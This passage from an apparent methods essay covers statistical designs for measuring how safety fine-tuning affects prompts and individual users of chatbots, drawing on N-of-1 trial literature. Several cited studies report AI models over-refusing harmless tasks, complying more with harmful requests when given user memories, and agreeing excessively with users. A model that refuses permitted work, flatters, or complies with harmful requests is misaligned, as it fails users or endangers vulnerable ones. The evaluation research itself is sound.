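Safety teams often collect prompts that made an existing model misbehave. OpenAI built its GPT-6 Astra test set around such difficult cases, and Llewellyn and colleagues note that people who build attack benchmarks often develop prompts step by step around a known weakness. These prompts are not exchangeable with the requests users will send.

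The first problem is that choosing prompts the old version failed can make the new version look better by luck alone. Suppose the old and new versions each have a 10% chance of answering any of 1,000 prompts badly. An evaluator runs each prompt once on the old version and keeps the 100 or so that get bad answers. The old version scored 0% on these prompts, and the new version will score about 90%. The selection produces the entire 90-point gain. Discarding the answers used for selection and sampling new ones from both versions removes this error.

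Fresh answers don't make the prompts representative, though. Prompts on which the old version really is weak have more room to improve than to get worse. The set also leaves out weaknesses peculiar to the new version, because nobody has searched for those yet. So the trial can measure the effect on these prompts accurately and still make the new version look better than it would on others.

In the antidepressant data that Gilbert and colleagues analysed, the average effect was −0.20 in log-odds across all 17 symptoms, but about −0.38 across the six core symptoms of depression. Researchers who measured only those six would report an effect almost twice as large for the same drug.

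An evaluator can reduce the bias by searching equally hard for failures of both versions. It also helps to group prompts by how they entered the benchmark, with a separate group for prompts that nobody selected for difficulty.

### Effects that depend on the baseline

The correlation ρ in the mixed model already allows the expected effect to vary with the baseline. The model treats each prompt's baseline and effect as a pair, and these pairs can be exchangeable even when the effects alone are not.

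But ρ describes only a linear relationship. Suppose fine-tuning raises the success rate of prompts that started below 30% and doesn't change the others. A straight line fitted to these effects slopes downwards and could predict losses for the prompts with the highest baselines, even though their success rates didn't change. The analyst can fit a curve or group the prompts by baseline. To avoid regression to the mean, the analyst should use one half of the old version's answers to form the groups and the other half to calculate the effects.

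### Benchmark prompts and real traffic

Even a well-fitted model gives an average for the benchmark's mix of prompts, which can be very different from what users send. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average embedding similarity was 0.19 among the benchmark prompts but only 0.055 between them and the real queries. A measure based on shared words gave nearly the same result.

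This comparison is rough because everyday chat is so varied that its average similarity to any narrow set of prompts would be low. Kaur also notes that the collection represents ordinary use and that no large public collection of real attacks appears to exist. The benchmarks may therefore resemble real attacks much more closely than they resemble ordinary chat.

If the evaluator knows how common each group is in real traffic, reweighting the group averages is simple:

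average effect in traffic = sum over groups of (share of traffic × average effect in the group)

In the two-group example, harmless prompts make up 10% of the benchmark and the average effect is +6 points. If they make up 25% of the traffic, the average effect is zero, and if they make up 40%, it is −6 points.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise when a small group of prompts represents a large share of traffic. When 100 prompts represent 40% of traffic, the standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.0 points. Weighting also assumes that benchmark prompts are exchangeable with real requests from the same group. The dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest may provoke far more refusals than the harmless questions that users ask. Weighting also cannot correct for kinds of requests that are missing from the benchmark.

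### Choosing a remedy

Group means are the best remedy when the evaluator knows the groups in advance. Other methods need less prior knowledge but more data or stronger assumptions.

| Remedy | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group means | The evaluator can label the groups beforehand | Small groups give imprecise means |
| Covariates, such as similarity to the training examples | Effects change gradually with something measurable | The analyst must choose the shape of the relationship |
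| Effects for templates or clusters | Many prompts are variants of each other | Results depend on how the prompts are clustered |
| A mixture of several bell curves | Distinct groups exist but nobody has labelled them | Needs many repeats and can be unstable to fit |
| A distribution with heavier tails | A few prompts have extreme effects | Does not identify what they have in common |
| Clustering of the effects themselves | Many units have nearly the same effect | Slow to fit, and may produce overlapping groups |

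A *mixture model* estimates the groups from the results. In the two-group example, suppose its estimates of each group's size, mean and spread are correct, but the prompts are unlabelled. With ten repeats, a prompt with an observed loss of 0.30 has only a 34% chance of belonging to the losing group, because that group is small and prompts in the other group can easily show the same loss by chance. The prompt's estimated effect is −0.05, hardly better than the −0.03 from a single bell curve. With fifty repeats, the chance rises to about 99% and the estimate reaches −0.30, so having the correct label from the start would save many repeats.

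If a few effects may be extreme, the analyst can replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. This makes effects far from the average more probable under the model, so it shrinks them less when there is enough data to show they are real. However, the t distribution is symmetric and allows for large gains as readily as large losses, so it is a poor match for a fine-tuning run that helps most prompts slightly but badly damages one group.

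Recent work on N-of-1 trials clusters the effects directly. *Identifying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Aggregated N-of-1 Trials Using Bayesian Analyses*, by Al-Mamun and Chapple, uses a prior under which each patient's effect either has its own value or exactly equals another patient's. They compared this model with an ordinary hierarchical model and applied it to 38 patients with Raynaud phenomenon, a circulation disorder, who rated their symptoms from 0 to 10.

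Both methods found one patient who improved on the treatment and one who seemed to get worse. For the second patient, the ordinary model estimated a rise in symptoms of 1.28 points, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.38. Clustering reduced the estimate to 0.98, with a wider interval, from −0.17 to 2.40, that included zero. The three largest clusters also had most of their patients in common. On these data, clustering pulled the unusual patients closer to the rest and did not reveal clearly separate groups. It might be more useful with prompts, which can be repeated far more times.

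### Residuals and hidden groups

After fitting the model, the analyst can check for missed groups by comparing each prompt's observed effect with what the model expected:

residual = (d_i − expected effect) / √(τ² + s²)

If the model is right, the residuals average zero for every kind of prompt and have a standard deviation of about 1. In the two-group example with a single bell curve, the harmless prompts have an average residual of −1.4. A residual of −1.4 for a single prompt is unremarkable, because about 8% of prompts would fall below it by chance. But an average over 100 prompts should stay within about 0.2 of zero, so the poor fit is unmistakable once the analyst averages the residuals of the harmless prompts.

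The analyst should therefore average the residuals by topic, language, length, source, position in the benchmark file and any other recorded feature. Position matters because a run of losses could mean that similar prompts are next to each other in the file. A commenter on the Gelman blog post points out that an exchangeable model leads to the same conclusion whether twelve successes come in a row or are scattered among failures. Checking 40 such features at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms, so any group found this way needs confirmation on new prompts.

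These checks find only groups that correspond to something the analyst has recorded. Lindley and Novick quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote that subgroups with different frequencies which we can't tell apart "must always exist". The overall shape of the results may still show that something is wrong, because large losses in one group lengthen the distribution's left tail and make its skewness negative. In the example, the observed effects would have a skewness of about −0.27 with ten repeats. For 1,000 prompts, chance alone would produce a skewness of about 0.08 in either direction, so the tail would probably be noticeable, but it would not show which prompts were responsible.

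A smaller group could go undetected. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts lose 30 points on average, the skewness is about −0.05, well within the range of chance. The model would also estimate a small spread and shrink the results strongly, so a typical prompt from this group, with a true loss of 30 points, would have an estimated *gain* of about 7 points. With 200 repeats per prompt, the standard error would fall to 5 points and each of the ten losses would stand out in the raw results. But more repeats can't reveal a loss on a kind of request that the benchmark doesn't include.

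## Running a trial on one user of a deployed model

Users send requests that no benchmark contains, so a trial on users can find losses that a trial on prompts would miss. One person alternates between the models from before and after safety fine-tuning, without knowing which is in use. Collecting answers is as easy as in a prompt trial, but the same person changes from one session to the next.

### Why a user can't be reset

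Unlike a prompt, a user can change between one attempt and the next. A user who remembers a refusal may word the request more carefully the next day, take it to another product or stop asking. Users also learn what the model is good at, form habits, and are busier in some weeks than in others. Some chat products save notes about the user and feed them into later conversations, so earlier conversations can also affect the model's later responses.

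*Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference between a person's average results on two treatments is an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect for that person if each result depends only on the current treatment, the person's lasting traits and passing chance events. Carryover, time trends and the influence of earlier results on later ones all break this condition. For example, if a bad answer on Monday makes a user distrust the model on Tuesday, Monday's version affects Tuesday's rating even though it is no longer running.

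Piccininni and colleagues suggest a check that uses only the sessions on one version. If the ratings in those sessions rise or fall over time, the simple comparison is unreliable. Finding no change is weak reassurance, because the check can easily miss a trend in a short trial.

Some of the user's adaptation is part of the effect the trial should measure. If the new version refuses a harmless question but the user gets an answer by rephrasing it, the loss is smaller than a prompt trial on the original wording would suggest. To see how much adaptation matters, the evaluator can also run a prompt trial of both versions on the user's opening messages and compare the results of the two trials.

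### Setting up the periods

Suppose the trial lasts eight weeks, with four one-week periods on each version. Konigorski and colleagues describe a common design that groups the periods into pairs and randomizes which treatment comes first in each pair.

Randomizing the order of the two versions keeps trends in the ratings from biasing the apparent effect. Suppose a user's ratings rise by 0.1 points a week on either version because the user is getting better at prompting. Four weeks on the old version followed by four on the new one would add 0.4 points to the apparent effect. Alternating weekly, starting with the old version, would add 0.1. Randomizing the order within each pair of weeks would add nothing on average, and at most 0.1 in either direction in any one trial.

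| Source of interference | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Notes the product saves about the user | Copy the existing notes into two separate stores at the start, one for each version |
| Unfinished conversations | Start a new conversation after every switch and hide the other version's conversations |
| Habits and expectations | Leave the first sessions after each switch out of the analysis |
| The user's guesses about the version | Keep the displayed name, speed and layout the same |
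| Deadlines, illness and other outside events | Switch several times, in random order |

With separate memory stores, the user may notice that the assistant has forgotten last week's conversation and work out that the version has changed. Asking the user to guess the version at the end of each period would show whether this happens. If the guesses are much better than chance, expectations may have influenced the ratings.

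The evaluator should record one result per session. The user's rating is not enough on its own, because someone who wanted dangerous help will rate a refusal badly, and someone who received bad medical advice may rate it highly. A judge who doesn't know which version of the model the user had should also score each session.

A gap between periods is a poor washout here, because a user who depends on the product might switch to a competitor's model in the meantime. Keeping them on the assigned version and discarding the first one or two sessions of each period is easier, but it hides whatever happens in those sessions. Liang and Recht (2023), in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*, give the example of two painkillers taken for two days at a time. One gives 1 unit of relief on the first day and 2 on the second, while the other gives 0 and then 2. A trial that measures only the second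 day finds them equal, although the first drug is better. Discarding early sessions makes sense when the question is how the user will fare in the long run, because a real release puts each user through the transition only once.

### A model for one user's sessions

The following model includes each of these influences. For session s in period k,

y_ks = a + δ · x_k + c · x_(k−1) + g · t_ks + u_k + e_ks

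Here y_ks is the rating, a is the user's baseline, and x_k is 1 if the period uses the new version and 0 if it uses the old one. The individual effect δ is now measured in rating points instead of the probability of an acceptable answer. Carryover from the previous period's version is c, and g is the trend over time t_ks. The deviation u_k applies to the whole period, as when the user has a stressful week, and has standard deviation σ_p. The noise e_ks applies to a single session and has standard deviation σ_s.

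The order of the periods determines whether the data can separate δ from c. Suppose δ is 0.5, c is 0.2 and there is no trend. If the versions strictly alternate, every period on the new version follows one on the old version and has an average rating of a + 0.5. Every period on the old version, except a possible first one, follows one on the new version and has an average rating of a + 0.2. The apparent effect is therefore 0.3 points. But a user who switched permanently to the new version would end up giving ratings averaging 0.7 points higher than if they had stayed on the old one, because both the effect and its carryover would apply.

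The method that Piccininni and colleagues use for carryover requires a schedule in which each treatment fills two consecutive periods at least once. Eight periods randomized in pairs have 16 possible orders, and only eight of these meet the requirement for both versions. The evaluator should draw the order from those eight.

Eight periods are too few to estimate carryover, trend and σ_p well for one person. Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid (2021), in *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials*, warn that one participant's data leave considerable uncertainty about how the measurements vary and correlate. Fitting many users together also helps with this, because the model can estimate typical values from all of them.

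### Why more periods help more than more sessions

With P periods on each version and n recorded sessions in each period, and with no trend or carryover, the standard error of one user's effect is

SE = √( (2 / P) × (σ_p² + σ_s² / n) )

This is a special case of the formula that Yang and colleagues derive for periods of any length and for correlated measurements. Take ratings on a seven-point scale, with σ_s = 1 and σ_p = 0.4. Four periods of five sessions on each version give

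SE = √( (2 / 4) × (0.16 + 0.20) ) = 0.42 points

| Periods per version | Sessions per period | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Unlimited | 0.28 |

Doubling the number of sessions reduces the standard error from 0.42 to 0.36 if the added sessions fall in the same periods, and to 0.30 if they fall in new periods. Extra sessions in a stressful week measure that week more precisely, but they don't average out the effect of the stress. An analyst who treated the original 20 sessions on each version as independent would report a standard error of 0.34 instead of 0.42.

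Very short periods would be best if switching cost nothing. But if the evaluator discards w sessions after each switch, the most precise use of a fixed number of sessions is to record

n = (σ_s / σ_p) × √w

sessions per period. Discarding two sessions gives about 3.5, and five is nearly as good.

Even this trial can detect only large effects. Estimating the variation from eight period averages widens the 95% interval to about one point on either side, and the trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result only if the true effect is at least about 1.4 points. Partial pooling makes better use of the data. Suppose the average effect across users is +0.2, true effects vary between users with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one user's ratings were 0.8 points lower on the new version. The weight on that user's own data is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.18) = 0.58, so the estimated effect for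 this user is −0.38, with an 88% probability that the new version is worse for them.

### Switching at every session

Washout throws data away in order to avoid carryover. Liang and Recht instead measure the carryover. Before every session, a coin flip decides the version. The rating in session t is then

y_t = g_0 · x_t + g_1 · x_(t−1) + g_2 · x_(t−2) + … + e_t

where g_0 is the immediate effect of the new version, g_1 is its effect one session later, and so on. To estimate g_1, the analyst compares ratings from sessions that came just after the new version with ratings from sessions that came just after the old one. The coin flips are independent, so the versions used in all other sessions balance out on average.

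The method assumes that the effects of successive sessions add up, that they follow the same pattern throughout the trial, and that they fade quickly. The second assumption fails if the user gradually learns to work around refusals. The other influences on the ratings, e_t, can follow any pattern, including a trend, as long as the choice of version doesn't affect them.

Liang and Recht simulated 35-day trials of two drugs, one twice as strong as the other, whose effects halved each day. When a daily coin flip decided which drug to give, the estimate of the immediate effect averaged 1.03 times its standard deviation. With a design that waited five days between treatments, it averaged 0.83 times. Neither ratio is high enough to tell the drugs apart reliably. The ratio grows with the square root of the trial's length, so a coin-flip trial would need about 130 days to reach a ratio of 2.

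Their estimator is also imprecise when ratings are far from zero. With 40 sessions and an average rating of 5, chance imbalance in the number of sessions each version gets would give it a standard error of about 1.6 points. Subtracting 5 from every rating before the analysis reduces this to about 0.3.

Online services already run trials like this, often called "switchback experiments". According to Liang and Recht, Netflix and LinkedIn use them to test recommendation and matching algorithms, and one published account describes showing a client a randomly chosen version of an app for 30 minutes at a time. Switching every 30 minutes suits film recommendations better than conversations, because a user may return to the same problem for days.

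#### How long to stay on one version

Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, ask which switching pattern gives the most precise estimate. They assume that each result depends on a fixed number, K, of the most recent treatments, including the current one. Choosing each treatment by coin flip is the best random pattern for estimating the effect of any one of those K treatments. For estimating the combined effect of several in a row, it is better to stay on each treatment for a block of time. The table applies their formulas to a user whose rating depends on the versions used in the latest five sessions (K = 5). Lower numbers mean a more precise estimate.

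| Switching pattern | Variance, effect after 2–4 sessions on the new version | Variance, effect after 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip before each session | 8 to 16 | 20 |
| Blocks of 5 sessions | 10 | 20 |
| Blocks of 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Blocks of 7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Blocks of 20 | 21 | 5 |

Blocks of fewer than five sessions can't measure either effect, for the same reason that strict alternation failed in the earlier example. Guo and Liang give the best block length as about K − 1 + √(K − 1), which is six sessions here. That rule fits the middle column, but for the lasting effect, which matters most for a release, longer blocks are always better under their formula. This result assumes that the user has neither good and bad weeks nor a remaining trend, but real users have both.

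The patterns also fail under different wrong assumptions. When Guo and Liang simulated a slow upward trend that the analysis ignored, fixed blocks underestimated a true effect of 3 by 1.26, while coin flips were off by 0.08. When carryover lasted one step longer than the analysis assumed, coin flips underestimated a true effect of 4 by about 1, and fixed blocks were almost exactly right. Both problems are likely for a chatbot user, so blocks of about a week in random order, with a trend term in the analysis, are a reasonable compromise.

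### Looking at the results early

Users may want to know how their trial is going, and a developer may want to end it once the answer is clear. But testing after every period and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. Malenica, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials*, simulated 1,000 trials of two treatments with identical effects and ran a t-test after each block. By the sixth block, about 60% of trials had given a false positive. Repeated testing explains only part of this, since five tests on independent data would give a false positive in about 14% of trials. Correlated measurements within a block may explain the rest.

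Malenica and colleagues replace the ordinary confidence interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals, one for each look at the data, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as an interval excludes zero. Every period must have some chance of using either version, so the schedule can't be fixed in advance. The results must also stay within limits, which a seven-point scale guarantees. The 95% guarantee is only approximate in short trials.

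Even with the best choice of settings, their formula widens the interval to about 3.0 standard errors on each side, from the usual 1.96. Halfway through the eight-week trial, the standard error is 0.6, so the estimated effect would have to exceed about 1.8 points for the trial to stop. In the simulations that included an effect, trials stopped after 31 to 33 blocks on average. A trial with eight periods will rarely end early by this rule, though one that switches every day for several months might.

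### Harms that switching can't measure

Rare, severe failures are even harder to rule out in a single-user trial than in a prompt trial, because twenty sessions without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 14% per session. Monitoring many users is a better way to find them.

A trial on one user also can't measure slow effects. If heavy use of a very agreeable model makes someone lonelier over six months, one-week periods will show no effect or will spread the harm evenly over both versions. Irreversible effects are a bigger problem because they carry over into every later period. Piccininni and colleagues give the example of two vaccines that each provide lifelong immunity. After a person receives the first, nobody can learn how the second would have worked in that person. Similarly, a user who learns how to make a poison from the old version still knows it after switching to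 the new one. Measuring lasting effects requires assigning different users to each version for a long time, so the two versions can no longer be compared within the same user.

Dropout can also hide harm. *Bayesian adaptive N-of-1 trials for estimating population and individual treatment effects* (Senarathne, Overstall and McGree, 2019) draws on a series of trials of a drug for cancer-related fatigue, in which only 22 of the 43 enrolled patients provided complete data for all six periods. Healthy users have other reasons to leave, such as a bad answer. If they tend to quit during periods on the worse version, the remaining sessions will understate its harm, so the evaluator should record when each user left and which version they were using.

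### Consent and stopping for harm

Doctors disagree about whether an N-of-1 trial is treatment or research. Stunnenberg, Deinum and colleagues (2020), in *N-of-1 Trials*, cite a survey of 59 American ethics boards in which 43% regarded such trials as research and 22% as ordinary care. Under their own guideline, written for a Dutch hospital, a trial counts as care if it aims to improve that patient's treatment, uses a justified drug, adds no burdensome measurements and reports only individual results. Combining patients' results to estimate a group effect makes it research, which requires ethics board approval and written consent.

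The guideline doesn't bind software companies, but a safety trial with partial pooling would clearly count as research under it. Accepting a product's general terms of service is a poor substitute for consent. The user should know that the versions differ in their safety training, that the product will switch between them without notice, that other people or models will read the conversations, and that they can leave at any time. Telling the user this doesn't reveal which version is running in a given week.

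Whether it is fair to give someone the less protected version depends partly on timing. Before the new version is released, everyone uses the old one, so the trial reduces a participant's time on it. After the release, putting a user back on the old version takes away a protection they already had. That is hard to justify if prompt trials have shown that the old version gives dangerous answers to the kinds of questions this user asks. People at risk of self-harm, for example, should not take part in such a trial. A participant's consent also doesn't cover anyone they attack with the old version's help. Requests for help harming others should be tested in prompt trials instead, or screened by a filter that applies to both versions.

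A trial can reduce the burden on participants by assigning the better-performing version more often as results come in. Senarathne and colleagues compare several adaptive designs, including one that assigns each treatment with the probability that it is the better one for that patient. This gives the user more time on the version that seems to suit them, but unequal groups make the estimated effect less precise. Using one version for 80% of the sessions raises the standard error by about 25% compared with an even split, if sessions are independent. The favored version also becomes more common later in the trial, so a trend in the ratings could be mistaken for a difference between the versions.

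A trial should stop for harm much sooner than a confidence sequence would allow. One seriously dangerous answer, a report of distress or a request to leave should end the trial for that user at once, without a significance test. For milder losses, the developer could stop when the statistical model puts the probability that one version is at least a point worse for this user at, say, 90%. The developer should then report the pooled estimate, because the raw loss will usually be exaggerated, as it is for prompts flagged in a first round of sampling.

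## When users are not exchangeable

Pooling users, like pooling prompts, is reasonable only if we have no reason beforehand to expect different effects for some of them than for others. But users differ in their health, money and skills, so an answer that helps one person can endanger another. They also choose their own prompts, and some use the model a hundred times as often as others.

### One answer, rated for different people

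*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48 questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, such as how to lose weight without going to a gym. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable users faced several risks at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both with no information about the user and with a specific profile. The table averages the ratings over the three models.

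| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The models that generated the answers were not given the profiles, so each row contains ratings of the same answers for different people. A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe".

One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The diet plan she received recommends eating less, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist. This is ordinary advice for most people, but it could trigger a relapse in her. The plan advises people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end.

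Users could reduce the danger by telling the model about themselves. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. With the five facts professionals considered most relevant, the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable users shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, and from a little over 2 points to about 1.4 in health. Facts ordinary users said they would likely mention worked about as well, because the two lists mostly overlapped. Some of the remaining gap may be noise. The published gaps appear to be averages of absolute differences, which can't reach zero while the judge's ratings vary at random.

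The size of the drop from 5 to 3 is uncertain. No experts checked the judge's ratings, and the study used only three invented profiles per vulnerability level in each topic. The instructions also allowed the judge to rate an answer one point lower for a highly vulnerable user, which could account for up to half of the drop. The study compares users, not model versions, so it does not measure the effect of a safety intervention.

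A trial on users needs a judge who knows something about them. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to ask about eating disorders before it writes a diet plan. For a 17-year-old girl, this changes an unacceptable answer into an acceptable one. A judge who hadn't seen her profile would accept both answers and record an effect of zero.

### Whether models adjust to a known user

The U-SafeBench benchmark tests what models do when they have the relevant information. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) defines a *user-specific unsafe response* as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. A model has *user-specific safety* if it recognizes such a response and refuses to give it. For example, knowing the dangerous dose of a sleeping pill is useful to most people but could help someone with depression attempt suicide.

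The benchmark has 157 profiles, based on medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 instructions that would be unsafe to fulfil for the given user. Eighteen models refused an average of only 18.6% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of instructions paired with a harmless profile. All these models are at least two years old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

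The scoring rule is debatable too. It counts only refusals as safe, so a careful answer with a warning would probably fail. A model also fails if it tells someone with a past arson conviction how to start a fire quickly, even though that person may be going camping. *PSG-Agent* (2025) argues that profession and risk tolerance also affect what is safe for a user, which would create even more cases where people could disagree about the right response.

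### How personal history changes the model's behaviour

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how an assistant's memories, the notes it saves about a user, affect its response to harmful requests. They gave five models the conversation histories of ten fictional people, using five memory systems. The memories were harmless. GPT-4o fulfilled 14.5% of the harmful requests without memory and between 24.5% and 29.3% with it. Across all models and memory systems, the relative increase ranged from 16% to 244%.

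The increase was largest when the memories matched the topic of the request. Guo and colleagues think the memories make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, a model that knows someone likes hiking might assume that a question about fire is about a campfire. The increase also varied by character. On requests written to suit each character, it was largest for a woman who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support. It was small for a man who mostly discussed his daily routine.

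Personal information can also make models more cautious. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models 176 tasks to carry out with software tools, in harmful and harmless versions. Some prompts began with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, and some of these added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks without a description, 38.1% with one, and 46.0% when the description mentioned the condition. Refusals of harmful tasks usually rose too. The added effect of mentioning the condition was mostly modest, and not statistically significant for some models.

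The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of personal information, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results. Memory can affect other behaviour too. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), failures from excessive agreement with the user rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it.

None of these studies compared a model before and after safety fine-tuning. But if the baseline depends on the user's history, the effect of fine-tuning may depend on it too. A prompt trial in a blank conversation could then show a gain that disappears for a user with a year of stored notes.

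### Separating users from their prompts

If fine-tuning makes one user's results worse, the cause may be something about the user or something about their requests. A model with *crossed effects* includes both. For user u, prompt i and version x (0 for old, 1 for new),

log-odds of an acceptable answer = a_u + c_i + x · (m + b_u + d_i + h_ui)

Here a_u and c_i are the baselines for the user and the prompt, and m is the average effect of fine-tuning. The term b_u is the amount by which the effect differs for this user on all prompts, and d_i is the amount by which it differs for this prompt with all users. The last term, h_ui, belongs to the particular pairing, such as a diet question from someone recovering from anorexia. In brms, with one row per answer, the model is

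`acceptable ~ arm + (arm | user) + (arm | prompt) + (arm | user:prompt)`

Ordinary use often can't separate these terms. Suppose Ann asks only medical questions and loses 10 points, while Ben asks only coding questions and gains 10. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Ann, medical | Ann, coding | Ben, medical | Ben, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of question matters | −10 | +10 | −10 | +10 |
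| The user matters | −10 | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Each matters equally | −10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Only Ann's medical questions suffer | −10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The data cover only the first and last columns of results, where the values are the same in every row, so more conversations of the same kind would not help separate user effects from prompt effects. The model would still divide the effect between users and prompts, but the priors would determine the split. The trial can estimate the new version's effect on Ann for the questions she actually asks, which is enough to show that it is worse for her at present. These results provide no basis for predicting what would happen if Ben asked a medical question.

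Giving different users the same prompts solves much of this problem. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) fitted a crossed model with partial pooling to data from 667 people, who answered questions alone and then with a chatbot's help. Each person received a random selection from 396 questions, and about 20 people answered each question. This overlap let them distinguish a capable person from one who received easy questions. But nobody answered the same question repeatedly under the same conditions, so the study could not estimate a separate effect for each pairing of person and question.

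Riedl and Weidmann found no individual whose expected results were credibly worse with the chatbot. But most people had answered only three questions without it, so they could easily have missed a real loss for one person. For this reason, Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individual users.

People may care less about the answers to assigned questions than about the answers to their own. A trial can include both kinds by asking each user to submit a few shared prompts among their usual ones.

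The new version can also change what people ask. If it refuses Ann's medical questions, she may stop asking them, and her remaining conversations will go well. Comparing the versions only on similar prompts would miss this loss, so it is safer to classify users by the requests they made before the trial.

### Averages per conversation and per user

Suppose ten heavy users have 900 conversations between them and gain 5 points each from fine-tuning, while ninety light users have 100 conversations between them and lose 3 points each.

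average per conversation = (900 × 5 − 100 × 3) / 1,000 = +4.2 points

average per user = (10 × 5 − 90 × 3) / 100 = −2.2 points

Both averages are correct. The first shows that more conversations go well, and the second shows that the typical user is worse off. A company that samples conversations at random from its logs will get the first average, even though 90% of its users got worse results.

Medical researchers who assign whole hospitals to a treatment face the same choice between averaging over patients and averaging over hospitals. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, explain that a mixed model may give neither average when the effect depends on a hospital's size. This is because the model weights each hospital by the precision of its data, which grows with the number of patients but not in proportion to it.

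The same happens with users. Suppose true effects also vary within the heavy and light groups, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and about half of all answers are acceptable. If a trial collected 5,000 conversations in the proportions above, split evenly between the versions, a mixed model that ignores the two groups would estimate an average effect of about +0.8 points. With 20,000 conversations, the estimate would be about −1 point. The true effects are the same in both trials, but the estimate changes because the longer trial gives light users relatively more weight.

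Kahan and colleagues recommend deciding which average the study needs and choosing an analysis with matching weights. In a trial on users, the analyst can estimate separate means for heavy and light users, then weight them by number of users or number of conversations. The choice of weights can change a study's conclusion. In one trial reanalysed in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, the effect was statistically significant when each participant had equal weight, but not when each cluster did.

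For a release decision, the average per user is the better guide to how many people an update leaves worse off. The average per conversation is more useful for forecasting the total number of bad answers. Publishing both would show whether they conflict.

### Fairness to users with little data

Light users' own data also have less influence on their estimates. In the earlier example, with an average effect of +3 points and a spread of 15, shrinkage reduced a 30-point loss to an estimated loss of 7 when there were ten answers from each version. For a user who truly lost 30 points, the estimate would on average show a loss of 24 after 100 conversations on each version, but no loss after two. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* reports the same pattern for kidney centres with few observations.

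The argument for pooling is that small samples produce extreme results by chance. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, examined death rates at 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named the hospitals with the highest and lowest rates. The rates varied more among small trusts, as expected from random variation alone. If fine-tuning has no effect and half of all answers are acceptable, 17% of users with five conversations on each version will still appear to have had their share of acceptable answers fall by 40 percentage points or more. With fifty conversations on each version, almost none will. Without pooling, a list of the worst-affected users would consist mostly of people who had used the model very little.

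With ten conversations on each version and the same spread of 15 points, pooling reduces the expected squared error only for people whose true effect is within about 31 points of the average. If effects follow a bell curve, that covers about 96% of users. The unpooled estimate would be better for the other 4%, who have the largest gains and losses.

The fairness objection is that the 4% may share a trait, such as an illness or a disability. The flaw would be minor if they were a random selection. If 1% of users have an eating disorder and fine-tuning makes answers worse for them, they hardly affect the average, and the model shrinks the estimate of each one's loss towards the gains of the majority. The same error occurred with harmless prompts when the model pooled them with a much larger group of harmful ones.

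Small units can also differ from large ones for reasons other than chance. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* combined 17 studies and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were about 10% lower at hospitals that treated many sepsis patients, although results varied widely between studies. Shrinking a small hospital's death rate towards the overall average would therefore tend to make the hospital look safer than it is. Similarly, light users of a chatbot may have less practice at rephrasing a refused question, so a stricter model could hurt them more.

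### Private characteristics and volunteers

Separate group means would reduce this unfairness, but the evaluator would need to know which group each user belongs to. Many users would not want to disclose their health, debts or criminal record. It may also be unclear which facts matter. Kempermann and colleagues asked ten professionals per topic to rank 14 facts by relevance to safe advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the professionals' agreement was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits.

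Collecting the information can also disturb the trial. Yildirim's results show that a single sentence about mental health can change how often a model refuses. The evaluator should therefore collect the information in a separate survey and keep it out of the conversation, unless the user would normally mention it.

People who agree to take part in a trial may be more interested in AI, more confident with it or less worried about privacy than those who don't. Responsible researchers also exclude some of the people at greatest risk. Suppose fine-tuning lowers vulnerable users' scores by 16 points and raises everyone else's by 4. If vulnerable people make up 20% of users, the average effect is zero. If they make up only 5% of trial participants, the average effect in the trial will be a gain of 3 points.

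Reweighting has the same limits here as for prompts, because vulnerable people who volunteer may differ from those who did not volunteer or were excluded. Kempermann and colleagues note that collections of donated conversations also have limited coverage and may not be representative. They suggest that the European Union's Digital Services Act could give approved researchers access to more complete records, if its rules for the largest online services apply to chatbots.

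### Remedies and their costs

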